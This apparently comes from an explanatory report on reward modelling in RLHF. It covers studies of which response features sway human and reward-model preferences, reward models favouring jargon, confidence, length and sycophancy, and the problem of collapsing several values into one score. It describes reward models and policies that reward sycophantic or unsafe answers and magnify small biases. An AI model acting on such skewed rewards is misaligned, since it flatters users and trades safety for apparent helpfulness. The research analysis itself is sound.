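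They first turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using only a few features. It learned 32 features per dataset, about four of which were active in a typical pair. For each feature, GPT-5 looked at five pairs with a strong value and described how the responses differed. A second model checked each description on new pairs. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, after accounting for length.

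The features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same comparisons reached 0.766, so a few readable features achieved about two thirds of its improvement over chance. In one dataset, where some annotators had written down their reasons, at least one active feature matched the stated reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. So overall choices contain a good deal of information about people's criteria, even though each choice records only a winner.

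| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

LMArena is a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots. The refusal feature was strongest in pairs where one chatbot rightly refused a toxic request and the other often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. They can hardly have missed the refusal, as they might miss a factual error, so their votes probably record what they wanted, although Movva and colleagues call the votes misaligned. A developer who changes these votes is overruling the voters. That may well be justified,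 but not on the grounds that the voters overlooked something.

After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability had a negative weight because it was irrelevant to the prompts. The weight could be misread as a sign that Community Alignment's annotators disliked environmentalism, but 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these comparisons might still learn to penalize sustainability where it is relevant.

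A dataset can also fail to show that people care about a criterion if its responses rarely differ on it. When two responses are equally accurate, for example, a developer can't learn from the choice between them how much people value accuracy. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from one model, which was told to write four answers with diverse values, and they differed more in content.

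The method reveals little about factuality. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. Each weight also averages over people with different preferences. The researchers estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, although most preferred lists.

### Do reward models inherit the problem?

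Movva and colleagues also tested whether LMArena's votes make a reward model unsafe. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the votes and tested it on RewardBench 2. On the safety questions, it picked the right response only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. They then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 comparisons with the strongest refusal feature and retrained the model. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. Since only the labels had changed, this is good evidence that the low safety accuracy came from the voters' preferences.

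Reward models can also exaggerate a weak preference in their training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they used a language model to write 100 pairs of responses meant to differ only in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models trained on the same public data.

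The reward models disagreed with the majority of three people 39.4% of the time on average, and more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choice and −0.12 with the human choice. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because when people are evenly split on a pair, the majority of three is close to a coin toss.

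The training data contained only a slight preference for jargon. When one response used jargon and the other didn't, annotators chose the jargon 54.4% of the time. If a Bradley-Terry model learns this rate for pairs that differ in nothing else, the gap between the two scores is

$$\log \frac{0.544}{0.456} \approx 0.176$$

This gap is small but always favors the response with jargon, so that response gets the higher score in every such pair, even though people would choose it only slightly more than half the time. Counting which response scores higher therefore makes the reward model's preference for jargon look much stronger than the annotators' preference was.

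Reinforcement learning can turn the same small gap into a real change in behaviour. With the same KL penalty as in the leap-year example, exact maximisation would multiply the odds of the jargon version by $e^{0.176/0.05}$, or about 34. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated response lost. This reduced the disagreement with people to 32.5%, but most of it remained.

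Reward models also favour confident answers, as people seem to. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led RewardBench 2 at the time. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers on four sets of questions. All five models tended to score wrong answers higher without this hedge than with it. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

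Some penalty for hedging is reasonable, since a correct answer is more useful when stated plainly, but hedging shouldn't make a correct answer rank below a wrong one. The result is consistent with the annotators' trust in assertive text and with the penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Fein and colleagues didn't trace it to particular labels, so people's judgements are a likely but unproven cause.

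### Is the information still inside the reward model?

Before a reward model gives its score, it represents the response as a hidden state $h$, a list of a few thousand numbers. The output layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so the score is $r = w \cdot h$. Two responses can have very different hidden states and still get the same score. If one pattern in the hidden state reflected truth and another reflected politeness, a false but polite response could score as high as a true but blunt one. Changing only the output layer's weights could then give the two responses different scores.

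In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such weights without labelling any criteria. For each of about 550,000 preference comparisons, they subtracted the rejected response's hidden state from the chosen one's. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences varied most. Each direction can serve as a new output layer, or head, that gives its own score.

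The top 100 heads were tested on pairs that differed in criteria such as user-friendliness and humour. With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, a single head trained in the usual way was right on 50.6% of the user-friendliness pairs, while the best of the 100 heads was right on 79.8%. For humour, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 96.4%, but for scientific rigour it stayed at 88.1%.

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers picked the best head using the same pairs on which they report its accuracy. Each category had a little over 80 pairs. With that many pairs, the best of 200 heads guessing at random (100 directions, each used in both orientations) would get about 65% right. The result for user-friendliness is well above that, so the hidden state probably contains something relevant. But the same head did best on both user-friendliness and humour, so the directions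 don't correspond neatly to separate criteria.

In a fairer test, Luo and colleagues used five example pairs per criterion to decide how much each head should count. Average accuracy on the 2-billion-parameter model was 90.0%, compared with 71.4% for the single head. However, 100 heads with random weights reached 84.8% by the same procedure, or 77.1% with a different kind of random weights. Much of the gain therefore came from the five examples, which the single head didn't get, rather than from principal component analysis.

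The success of the random heads is evidence that the score leaves out information. Random weights contain nothing learned from human preferences, so any information they extract must already be in the hidden state. That information need not have come from preference training, because the method also beat a single head, by 79.6% to 74.6%, on the hidden states of a chat model not trained as a reward model.

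In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six criteria directly with a benchmark called MRMBench. They kept each reward model fixed and trained a simple classifier to predict a label, such as "harmful" or "harmless", from its hidden state. They trained each classifier on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses and tested it on about 1,000 others. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy for two reward models and, as a baseline, the chat model LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first column of figures gives the share of the more common label in the training data.

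| Criterion | More common label | Chat model (8B) | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 53% | 80.4% | 90.9% | 54.5% |
| Helpfulness | 58% | 66.3% | 71.1% | 71.7% |
| Correctness | 60% | 69.4% | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| Coherence | 68% | 67.0% | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| Complexity | 87% | 89.1% | 91.1% | 90.9% |
| Verbosity | 75% | 79.1% | 82.2% | 82.2% |

Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences well but struggle to capture every criterion at once. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for the chat model, but no reward model was best on all six criteria.

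The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest, because always guessing the more common label already gives high accuracy on several criteria. RM-Gemma-2B and a very different 13-billion-parameter model have nearly the same six figures, though in a different order, and several models share the same 90.9% for complexity and 82.2% for verbosity. This would happen if many classifiers had learned to give the same answer every time, and the common labels were somewhat more common in the test data than in the training data. In that case, the best model clearly beats a constant guess only on harmlessness, with 90.9% against 54.5%. A table of constant-guess accuracies on the test data would show whether this explanation is right.

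A clear result would matter most for correctness. A reward model can't recognise a false claim about a pope unless it has learned the relevant history or can look it up. An ordinary reward model has no passages to check claims against, unlike Wu and colleagues' factuality model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes internal features that correspond to calculations or to ethical considerations such as privacy. But a feature that responds to ethical or technical language doesn't necessarily track whether a claim is true.

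Fein and colleagues' experiment with hedging offers better evidence, because they changed the hidden state and observed the effect on the score. They averaged the hidden states of hedged answers and of direct answers, and took the difference as a direction $p$. Scaling $p$ to length 1, they removed it from each hidden state before the output layer:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

After this change, the reward models tended to favour the direct wording on questions they had originally got right, and the hedged wording on questions they had got wrong. So the hidden state seems to have contained some information about how doubtful an answer was, but the general penalty for hedging had masked it. A developer could recover that information without retraining the model.

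### Length and sycophancy

Annotators often prefer longer responses, sometimes with good reason, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. In Hosking and colleagues' data, overall scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. Length is therefore partly a sign of quality, but a reward model is at fault if it gives higher scores for the extra words themselves.

To test this, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems, where a solution can grow longer without becoming more correct. They compared an incorrect solution with a correct one of similar length, and with a padded version of the correct solution almost three times as long. An older reward model did no better than chance on solutions of normal length, but often picked the correct solution when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution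 to a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to discourage verbosity, and seem to have overcorrected.

Removing the direction for length from the hidden state reduced both kinds of bias without lowering accuracy. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two common ways of correcting for length lowered a reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators actually wanted the longer answer. The paper argues that correcting one bias can shift training pressure onto others, because features such as length, formatting and confidence tend to occur together.

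Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, has been harder to remove. Fein and colleagues found it in all five reward models, and removing a single direction didn't fix it. Whether an answer is sycophantic depends on what the user believes and whether the user is right, so sycophancy is less likely than length to correspond to one simple pattern.

It is also less clear how far people's judgements are to blame. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparisons, people and reward models each chose the sycophantic response about half the time, while commercial language models acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time. But the people were judging replies to opinions the researchers had generated, such as the view that modern art is lazy. They may favour sycophantic replies more when the opinion is their own, as it usually is when users rate their own conversations.

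## Can one number represent several values at all?

The experiments with hidden states suggest that a reward model may contain information that its score leaves out. A stronger objection is that no single number (a scalar) could adequately represent several values, however good the labels and training. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, warn of a "scalar fallacy", in which a high score on one value masks a critical violation of another.

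Whether one number can represent several values depends on how it is used. It can rank the responses to a prompt under weak conditions, but reinforcement learning requires it to rank gambles between responses, which takes stronger conditions.

### Ranking responses

A single number per response can represent a person's ranking of a finite set of responses to a prompt, no matter how many values went into the ranking or how she weighed them. Her preferences must meet two conditions. She can compare any two responses, either preferring one or being indifferent (completeness), and if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C (transitivity). The worst response then gets 1, the next worst 2, and so on, with equal numbers for ties. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) states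 a version of this standard result.

The ranking can even give one value strict priority. Say that harmlessness is 0 or 1, helpfulness runs from 0 to 10, and every harmless response should rank above every harmful one. The score

$$r = 11 \times \text{harmlessness} + \text{helpfulness}$$

does this, since a harmful response gets at most 10 and a harmless one at least 11. Helpfulness can never compensate for harm. Bao and colleagues call for lexicographic constraints, which put the most important value first and use the others only to break ties. On a finite set, one number can express those too. Their objection is sound for weighted sums in which no weight is large enough to guarantee priority, but it isn't an objection to every scalar.

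The weights can also depend on context, because a reward model takes the prompt as input along with the response. It could weight factuality nine times as heavily as style in a medical answer, and style nine times as heavily as factuality in a limerick. This fails only if the prompt lacks the relevant context.

A single number doesn't record why one response ranks above another, so we can't use it alone to change how much each criterion counts. Here are three responses with scores on three criteria.

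| Response | Factuality | Relevance | Completeness | Sum | Sum with factuality doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

A developer who kept only the first sum has three scores of six. If she later decides that factuality should count double, she can't work out the new ranking from those scores.

### Preferences that go in a circle

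Suppose a judge prefers whichever response is better on more criteria. Y beats X on relevance and completeness, X beats Z on factuality and relevance, and Z beats Y on factuality and completeness. No single score can represent these preferences, because it would have to be higher for Y than for X, higher for X than for Z, and higher for Z than for Y.

Bradley-Terry training still produces scores when preferences form a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves that with unlimited data, the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the responses in the training data. X, Y and Z each win one match and lose one, so if all three appear equally often, each has an average win rate of one half and they all get the same score. The model then predicts even odds for every pair, although the judge would decide each pair the same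 way every time.

The scores depend on how often each of the three appears. If Z makes up half of the sampled responses, and X and Y a quarter each, X gets the highest score because it is compared with Z most often.

### Predicting preferences from pairs

A model can represent the cycle if it predicts the result of each match without first giving each response a score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, introduced one called the general preference model. In its simplest form it gives each response two numbers, $(a, b)$, and replaces the difference between scores with

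$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j$$

The probability that $i$ beats $j$ is $\sigma(s)$, as before. If $b$ is 1 for every response, $s$ is just $a_i - a_j$, so Bradley-Terry is a special case. In general, $a$ and $b$ can be the coordinates of an arrow, and $s$ is then the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from one to the other. If the arrows for Y, X and Z point in three directions 120 degrees apart, in that order, then Y beats X, X beats Z and Z beats Y. If each arrow has length 0.894, $s$ is 0.69 for each of these wins, which gives a probability of two thirds. Larger versions add up several such terms.

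The model processes each response once, as an ordinary reward model does. A classifier that reads two responses together can also represent cycles, but it has to process 45 pairs to compare ten responses.

Zhang and colleagues tested their general preference model on preference cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. They changed the criterion from pair to pair, so that honesty might decide between A and B, helpfulness between B and C, and honesty again between C and A. Their model got 100% of the pairs right, while a Bradley-Terry model got between 50.0% and 62.9%. No ranking of three responses can get more than two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so a model that gives each response a single score could get at most 66.7%.

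This shows that the model can learn cycles, but it isn't evidence that people have them. The cycles would disappear if the model received the criterion for each pair as input, since honesty alone gives one ranking and helpfulness another. One ordinary score per criterion, with a label for the criterion that decided each pair, would have represented every preference in this data. A developer could also have reweighted the scores afterwards.

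The results on ordinary preferences are mixed. On RewardBench, the best version of the general preference model scored 82.3% against 74.9% for Bradley-Terry with a 2-billion-parameter base model, and 91.9% against 90.6% with an 8-billion-parameter one. But each RewardBench question compares only two responses, which a single score can always order, so the gain probably comes from some other difference in how the models learn. In all four AlpacaEval comparisons after three rounds of training, policies trained with the general preference model had higher raw win rates but lower length-controlled win rates than those trained with Bradley-Terry. They also wrote longer answers. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) extends the approach by modelling the transitive and cyclic parts of preferences separately, though its cycles are also synthetic.

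A policy trained on pairwise predictions needs a different goal, because there is no longer a reward to maximise. Munos and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

$P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Suppose the judge picks one of the three criteria at random for each comparison, so that every win in the cycle has a probability of two thirds. A policy that always writes X then loses two thirds of its comparisons with a policy that always writes Y. A policy that writes X, Y and Z equally often wins half its comparisons with a policy that always writes any one of the three, since one half, two thirds and one third average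 to one half.

Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture suits a population with diverse preferences better than a policy that always gives the same response. If a small imbalance in the data gave X a slightly higher score, a policy that maximised the reward without a KL penalty would always write X, while the equilibrium would hardly change. The advantage is less obvious for a single user, because she still gets one of the three responses, picked at random.

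In a test on summarising Reddit posts, a large language model preferred the best Nash policy's summaries to an RLHF policy's 59.8% of the time. The researchers say this doesn't establish which method is better, partly because the two policies were trained using different models of preference.

### How common are cycles?

Much preference data can't reveal a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. InstructGPT's labellers ranked the responses to each prompt, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. Other datasets have only two responses per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three.

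When the data allow a test, researchers usually check for weak stochastic transitivity, which means that if A wins at least half its comparisons with B, and B wins at least half with C, then A wins at least half with C. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) cites reported violations in psychology and e-sports. It also notes that failing to find a violation isn't evidence that the condition holds, because there may be too little data.

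The largest set of human votes shows little sign of cycles. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. Statistical models that allow cycles predicted new votes hardly any better than models that don't. But each score here rates a chatbot across many prompts, so cycles among the responses to a single prompt could cancel out.

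Language models acting as judges produce cycles, in which they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a cycle rate of 10.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model judging overall quality. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles from preference data improved results on several tasks, and concludes that most of the cycles were noise.

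Chawla and colleagues disagree, at least about language models' own choices. They asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, atomic half-lives and people in moral dilemmas, and found inconsistencies too large to be random noise around a single ranking. One model would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete. A mixture of several transitive rankings often predicted the choices better, which would fit a judge who switches between criteria. However, the inconsistencies also appeared for city populations, where only one ranking is correct, so they needn't reflect a conflict of values. The test also checks for a stricter condition than the absence of cycles, so a model can fail it without having cyclic preferences.

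A single score cannot represent cyclic preferences, but there is little evidence that cycles are common in what people want from a response, so they are a weak practical reason to give up scores.

### What reinforcement learning adds

A policy gives a probability to every response, and training maximises the average reward, so the sizes of the gaps between scores matter as well as their order. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 rank three responses in the same order as scores of 0, 1 and 10. But a policy that gives the worst and best responses equally often averages 1 on the first scale and 5 on the second, while one that always gives the middle response averages 1 on both.

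In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

| Axiom | What it requires | Preferences that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can rank any two gambles, possibly as equal | Some options are incomparable |
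| Transitivity | Her rankings never go in a circle | She prefers whichever option wins on more criteria |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | No chance of harm is small enough to accept |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into two gambles, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better | She values variety for its own sake |

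Because of independence, no reward could rank the equal mixture of X, Y and Z above each of the three. The average reward of a mixture can't exceed the reward of its best member.

Bradley-Terry scores don't have to be utilities in this sense, even when they predict every comparison perfectly. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. A policy that writes the worst response two thirds of the time and the best response the rest of the time averages 0.73, while a policy that always writes the middle response averages 0.69. Yet people would prefer the middle response in 50.5% of comparisons between the two policies. The margin is tiny, but it shows that the policy with the higher average reward can have the lower win rate.

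Gambles also change the conclusion about strict priority. If an excellent harmless answer has a utility of 1, a dull harmless answer 0, and a harmful answer −1,000, a policy does better on average by trying for an excellent answer than by giving a dull one whenever the risk of harm is below 1 in 1,001. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. Someone who wants absolute priority for harmlessness has to reject continuity, so no utility can represent her preferences between gambles. Probably few people want this, because almost any useful answer about medicines or electrical wiring carries some small risk, and a policy that accepted no risk would refuse to give such an answer.

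The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that a single score can fail to represent strict priority even without gambles, if the quantities are continuous. Suppose harmlessness and helpfulness can each take any value from 0 to 1, and harmlessness always comes first. At each level of harmlessness, the least and most helpful responses need different scores, and the gap between those scores can't overlap with the gap at any other level. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of harmlessness. There aren't, because all the fractions can be listed one after another, while any such list of the numbers between 0 and 1 would leave some out. The proof doesn't apply directly to language models, because there are only finitely many texts up to a given length.

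### Neither better, worse nor equal

The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang question completeness. Suppose that, of the two answers about leap years, A explains why we have them, B gives the rule, and neither says anything false. A reader might think that neither answer is better. To test whether she considers them equally good, we can improve B slightly, for example by adding that 1900 was not a leap year. The new version, B+, is better than B. If A and B were exactly equal, B+ would also have to be better than A, but the reader may well deny this.

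Raz calls such options incommensurable. Chang argues that they are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In both views, a score misrepresents the case because it has to place B+ above A, or B below A, or both. The philosopher John Broome argues instead that "better" is vague, and that there is no fact about whether A is better than B.

A forced choice isn't necessarily a preference. The policy has to write something and the annotator has to pick something, but those choices may not reflect a complete ranking. If annotators pick between A and B at random, a reward model can fit the data by giving both the same score. Suppose they also prefer B+ to B 95% of the time. Bradley-Terry then predicts that they will prefer B+ to A 95% of the time, but people who find the two incomparable might still choose almost at random.

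A milder version of this pattern shows up in Chatbot Arena. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between two versions of the same chatbot were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts, relative to votes between unrelated chatbots. Where the scores imply a 70% win rate, the newer version of a chatbot would beat the older one about 76% of the time. Near-copies differ in few respects, so the better one is easy to spot, while choosing between very different answers is more a matter of taste. With one score per chatbot, the ranking can therefore be right even when the predicted win rates are wrong. The researchers say it is still a hypothesis that the same holds for one score per response. The pattern also doesn't prove incomparability, because people with complete preferences who judge with some random error would produce it too if their errors were similar for similar answers.

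A reward vector can leave A and B unranked if one response counts as better only when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule ranks B+ above B but ranks neither against A. It also leaves many other pairs undecided, and training a policy requires some way of deciding them.

### Is reward enough?

Reinforcement learning researchers have debated a broader version of this question. The reward hypothesis, associated with Richard Sutton, is that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward over time.

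In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further and proposed that maximising a single reward in a sufficiently rich environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence, including language and social skills. In their view, an agent with many abilities or objectives does not need a separate kind of goal for each. They regard problems with several objectives as special cases that a general solution to reward maximisation would also cover.

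Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single reward is the special case, a reward vector of length one. They argue that one number fixed in advance cannot represent every set of objectives. An agent that keeps its objectives separate can adapt when priorities change, and people can see which objective it gave up for another. They consider this especially important for safety, where a developer may not discover that a trade-off was wrong until the agent acts on it.

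In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling and colleagues proved that the hypothesis holds exactly when preferences satisfy the four axioms above and a fifth about time. Roughly, the fifth requires that delaying two outcomes by the same step changes the difference between them by a constant factor. The first four matter most when a reward model scores a complete response once. Anyone who rejects a single reward in principle therefore has to say which axiom people's goals violate.

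Vamplew and colleagues' practical argument doesn't require rejecting any of the axioms. They guarantee that suitable utilities exist, but not that anyone knows them before training. Even a developer with perfectly consistent values may not know how many irrelevant clauses are as bad as one false sentence until she sees what the policy writes. If she has kept separate scores, she can change the weights without collecting new labels, although in Wu and colleagues' experiments each new set of weights still required another training run.

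## What does one reward learn when people judged on different grounds?

The axioms for a single reward concern one person's preferences, but a preference dataset pools the judgements of many people. Where one annotator chose the safer response, another may have chosen the more useful one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influenced a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. It can be the annotator's identity, the criterion she was told to use, information available to her but not to the model, or a lapse of attention.

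The reward model has to give each response one score, so fitting it combines judgements made on different grounds. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the resulting scores rank responses by Borda count. In a Borda election, a candidate gets one point each time a voter ranks a rival lower. A response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other responses it could be compared with.

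### Why the fit amounts to a Borda count

Let $p(a, c)$ be the share of judgements that favour response $a$ over response $c$, across all hidden contexts, and suppose that every pair is equally common in the data. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, the derivative with respect to each response's score is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a, c)$$

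The right-hand side is $a$'s expected number of wins from one comparison with each rival, and the left-hand side is the model's prediction of that number. The fitted scores therefore match each response's total wins, as they did for X, Y and Z, but may not match the result for any particular pair.

If we add one half to both sides, as if each response had tied with itself, the left-hand side becomes $f(r(a))$, where $f(t) = \sum_c \sigma(t - r(c))$ and the sum runs over all responses, including $a$. Since $f$ is the same for every response and increases with $t$, a response with more wins must have a higher score.

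The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a scorer that can give each response any score. The best-fitting scores must also be finite, which they aren't if one response wins every comparison, unless the developer adds a small penalty on large scores. The pairs don't have to be equally common. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a version for responses drawn independently from any distribution, such as a language model's output. They also trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work Bradley and Terry unknowingly repeated.

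### A slight preference can outvote a strong one

Suppose annotators compare two answers about a medicine. In 80% of the comparisons they judge by readability, where answer A scores 1.0 and answer B scores 0.9. In the other 20% they judge by safety, where A scores 0 because it omits a dangerous interaction, and B scores 5.

If annotators always pick the answer that is better on the criterion they are using, A wins 80% of the comparisons, and the fitted score gap is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$ in A's favour. But A's average value is $0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$, while B's is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 5 = 1.72$. Raising B's value on safety from 5 to 500 would not change the fitted gap, because a comparison records which answer won and not by how much.

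Differences between people can affect a single reward in the same way as differences between criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of them from high-income families. The high-income applicants would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Training on the applicants' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who needed the information.

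Real annotators are less consistent than this, and their inconsistency helps the reward reflect how strongly they prefer one response. Suppose their choices on each criterion follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A gap of 0.1 in readability then splits them 52 to 48, while a gap of 5 in safety makes them nearly unanimous. A wins only 42% of all comparisons, so B gets the higher score. But once nearly everyone who judges safety picks B, making A more dangerous hardly lowers A's score.

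Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted scores rank responses by their average value if the hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. The ranking can go wrong when some responses divide people more than others do.

No algorithm can always recover the averages from comparisons. Suppose one response is worth 0 to everyone, and a second is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the other half, or 1 on average. In another population, the second response is worth 1 to half the annotators and −3 to the other half, or −1 on average. Both populations split evenly between the two responses, so their comparisons are identical.

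Ratings would recover the averages if everyone reported values on the same scale. That is a lot to ask of annotators, and averaging would give the most influence to whoever gave the most extreme ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this could also be dangerous.

### A third response can change the winner

Now suppose that 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

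| Response | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Total wins | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.4 | | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | | 0.4 | 0 |

If A and B were the only answers, A would score 0.41 higher. With C in the data, B scores 0.31 higher, and the model predicts that A will lose to B more often than not, even though 60% of people prefer A. Adding C didn't change anyone's preference between A and B, and everybody thinks C is worse than B. The majorities consistently rank A above B and B above C, so the cause isn't a cycle like the one among X, Y and Z.

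B is still a defensible winner because it is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count rewards broad acceptability rather than depth of support. Supporters see this as a preference for compromise, and critics say it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

As with X, Y and Z, the scores also depend on how often each response is sampled, which is harder to defend. If A and B are equally common, B scores higher than A only when C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. Language models often write many versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues point out that such near-duplicates can change the rewards of other responses. A model that produced more paraphrases of C would raise B's score relative to A's even if people's preferences stayed the same.

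How a developer prepares the data can also determine which response ranks first. If several people judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, A wins both its comparisons and comes first. According to Halpern and colleagues, many projects do this to remove noise, and it replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority comparisons each response wins.

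Under the Borda count, voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like A best claimed to rank the answers A, C, B, putting A's main rival last, the total wins would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A would win. A paid annotator has little reason to do this, but an organised group voting on a public website might.

### What happened when helpfulness and harmlessness were pooled

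In half of HH-RLHF, annotators chose the more helpful of two responses, and in the other half they compared the responses for harmfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, starting from Llama 2 7B, an outdated model from 2023. With the original pooled data, the reward model could usually infer the criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to get a harmful answer.

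The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite criterion, so that the prompt gave no clue to which criterion was used. They therefore tested pooling on a harder case than HH-RLHF as Anthropic published it.

The reward models were tested on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one unsafe, to prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary requests on which the model agreed with people about which response was more helpful.

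| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the unsafe response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten possible values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten possible values, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

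The pooled single-score model rated the unsafe response higher in a quarter of the pairs, almost seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone. An unsafe response does what the user asked, so it wins many comparisons on helpfulness, and those wins count towards its overall score.

The lower rows use the researchers' own method, distributional preference learning, which predicts a spread of values for each response. One version outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and gives the probability that $a$ beats $b$ as

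$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values.

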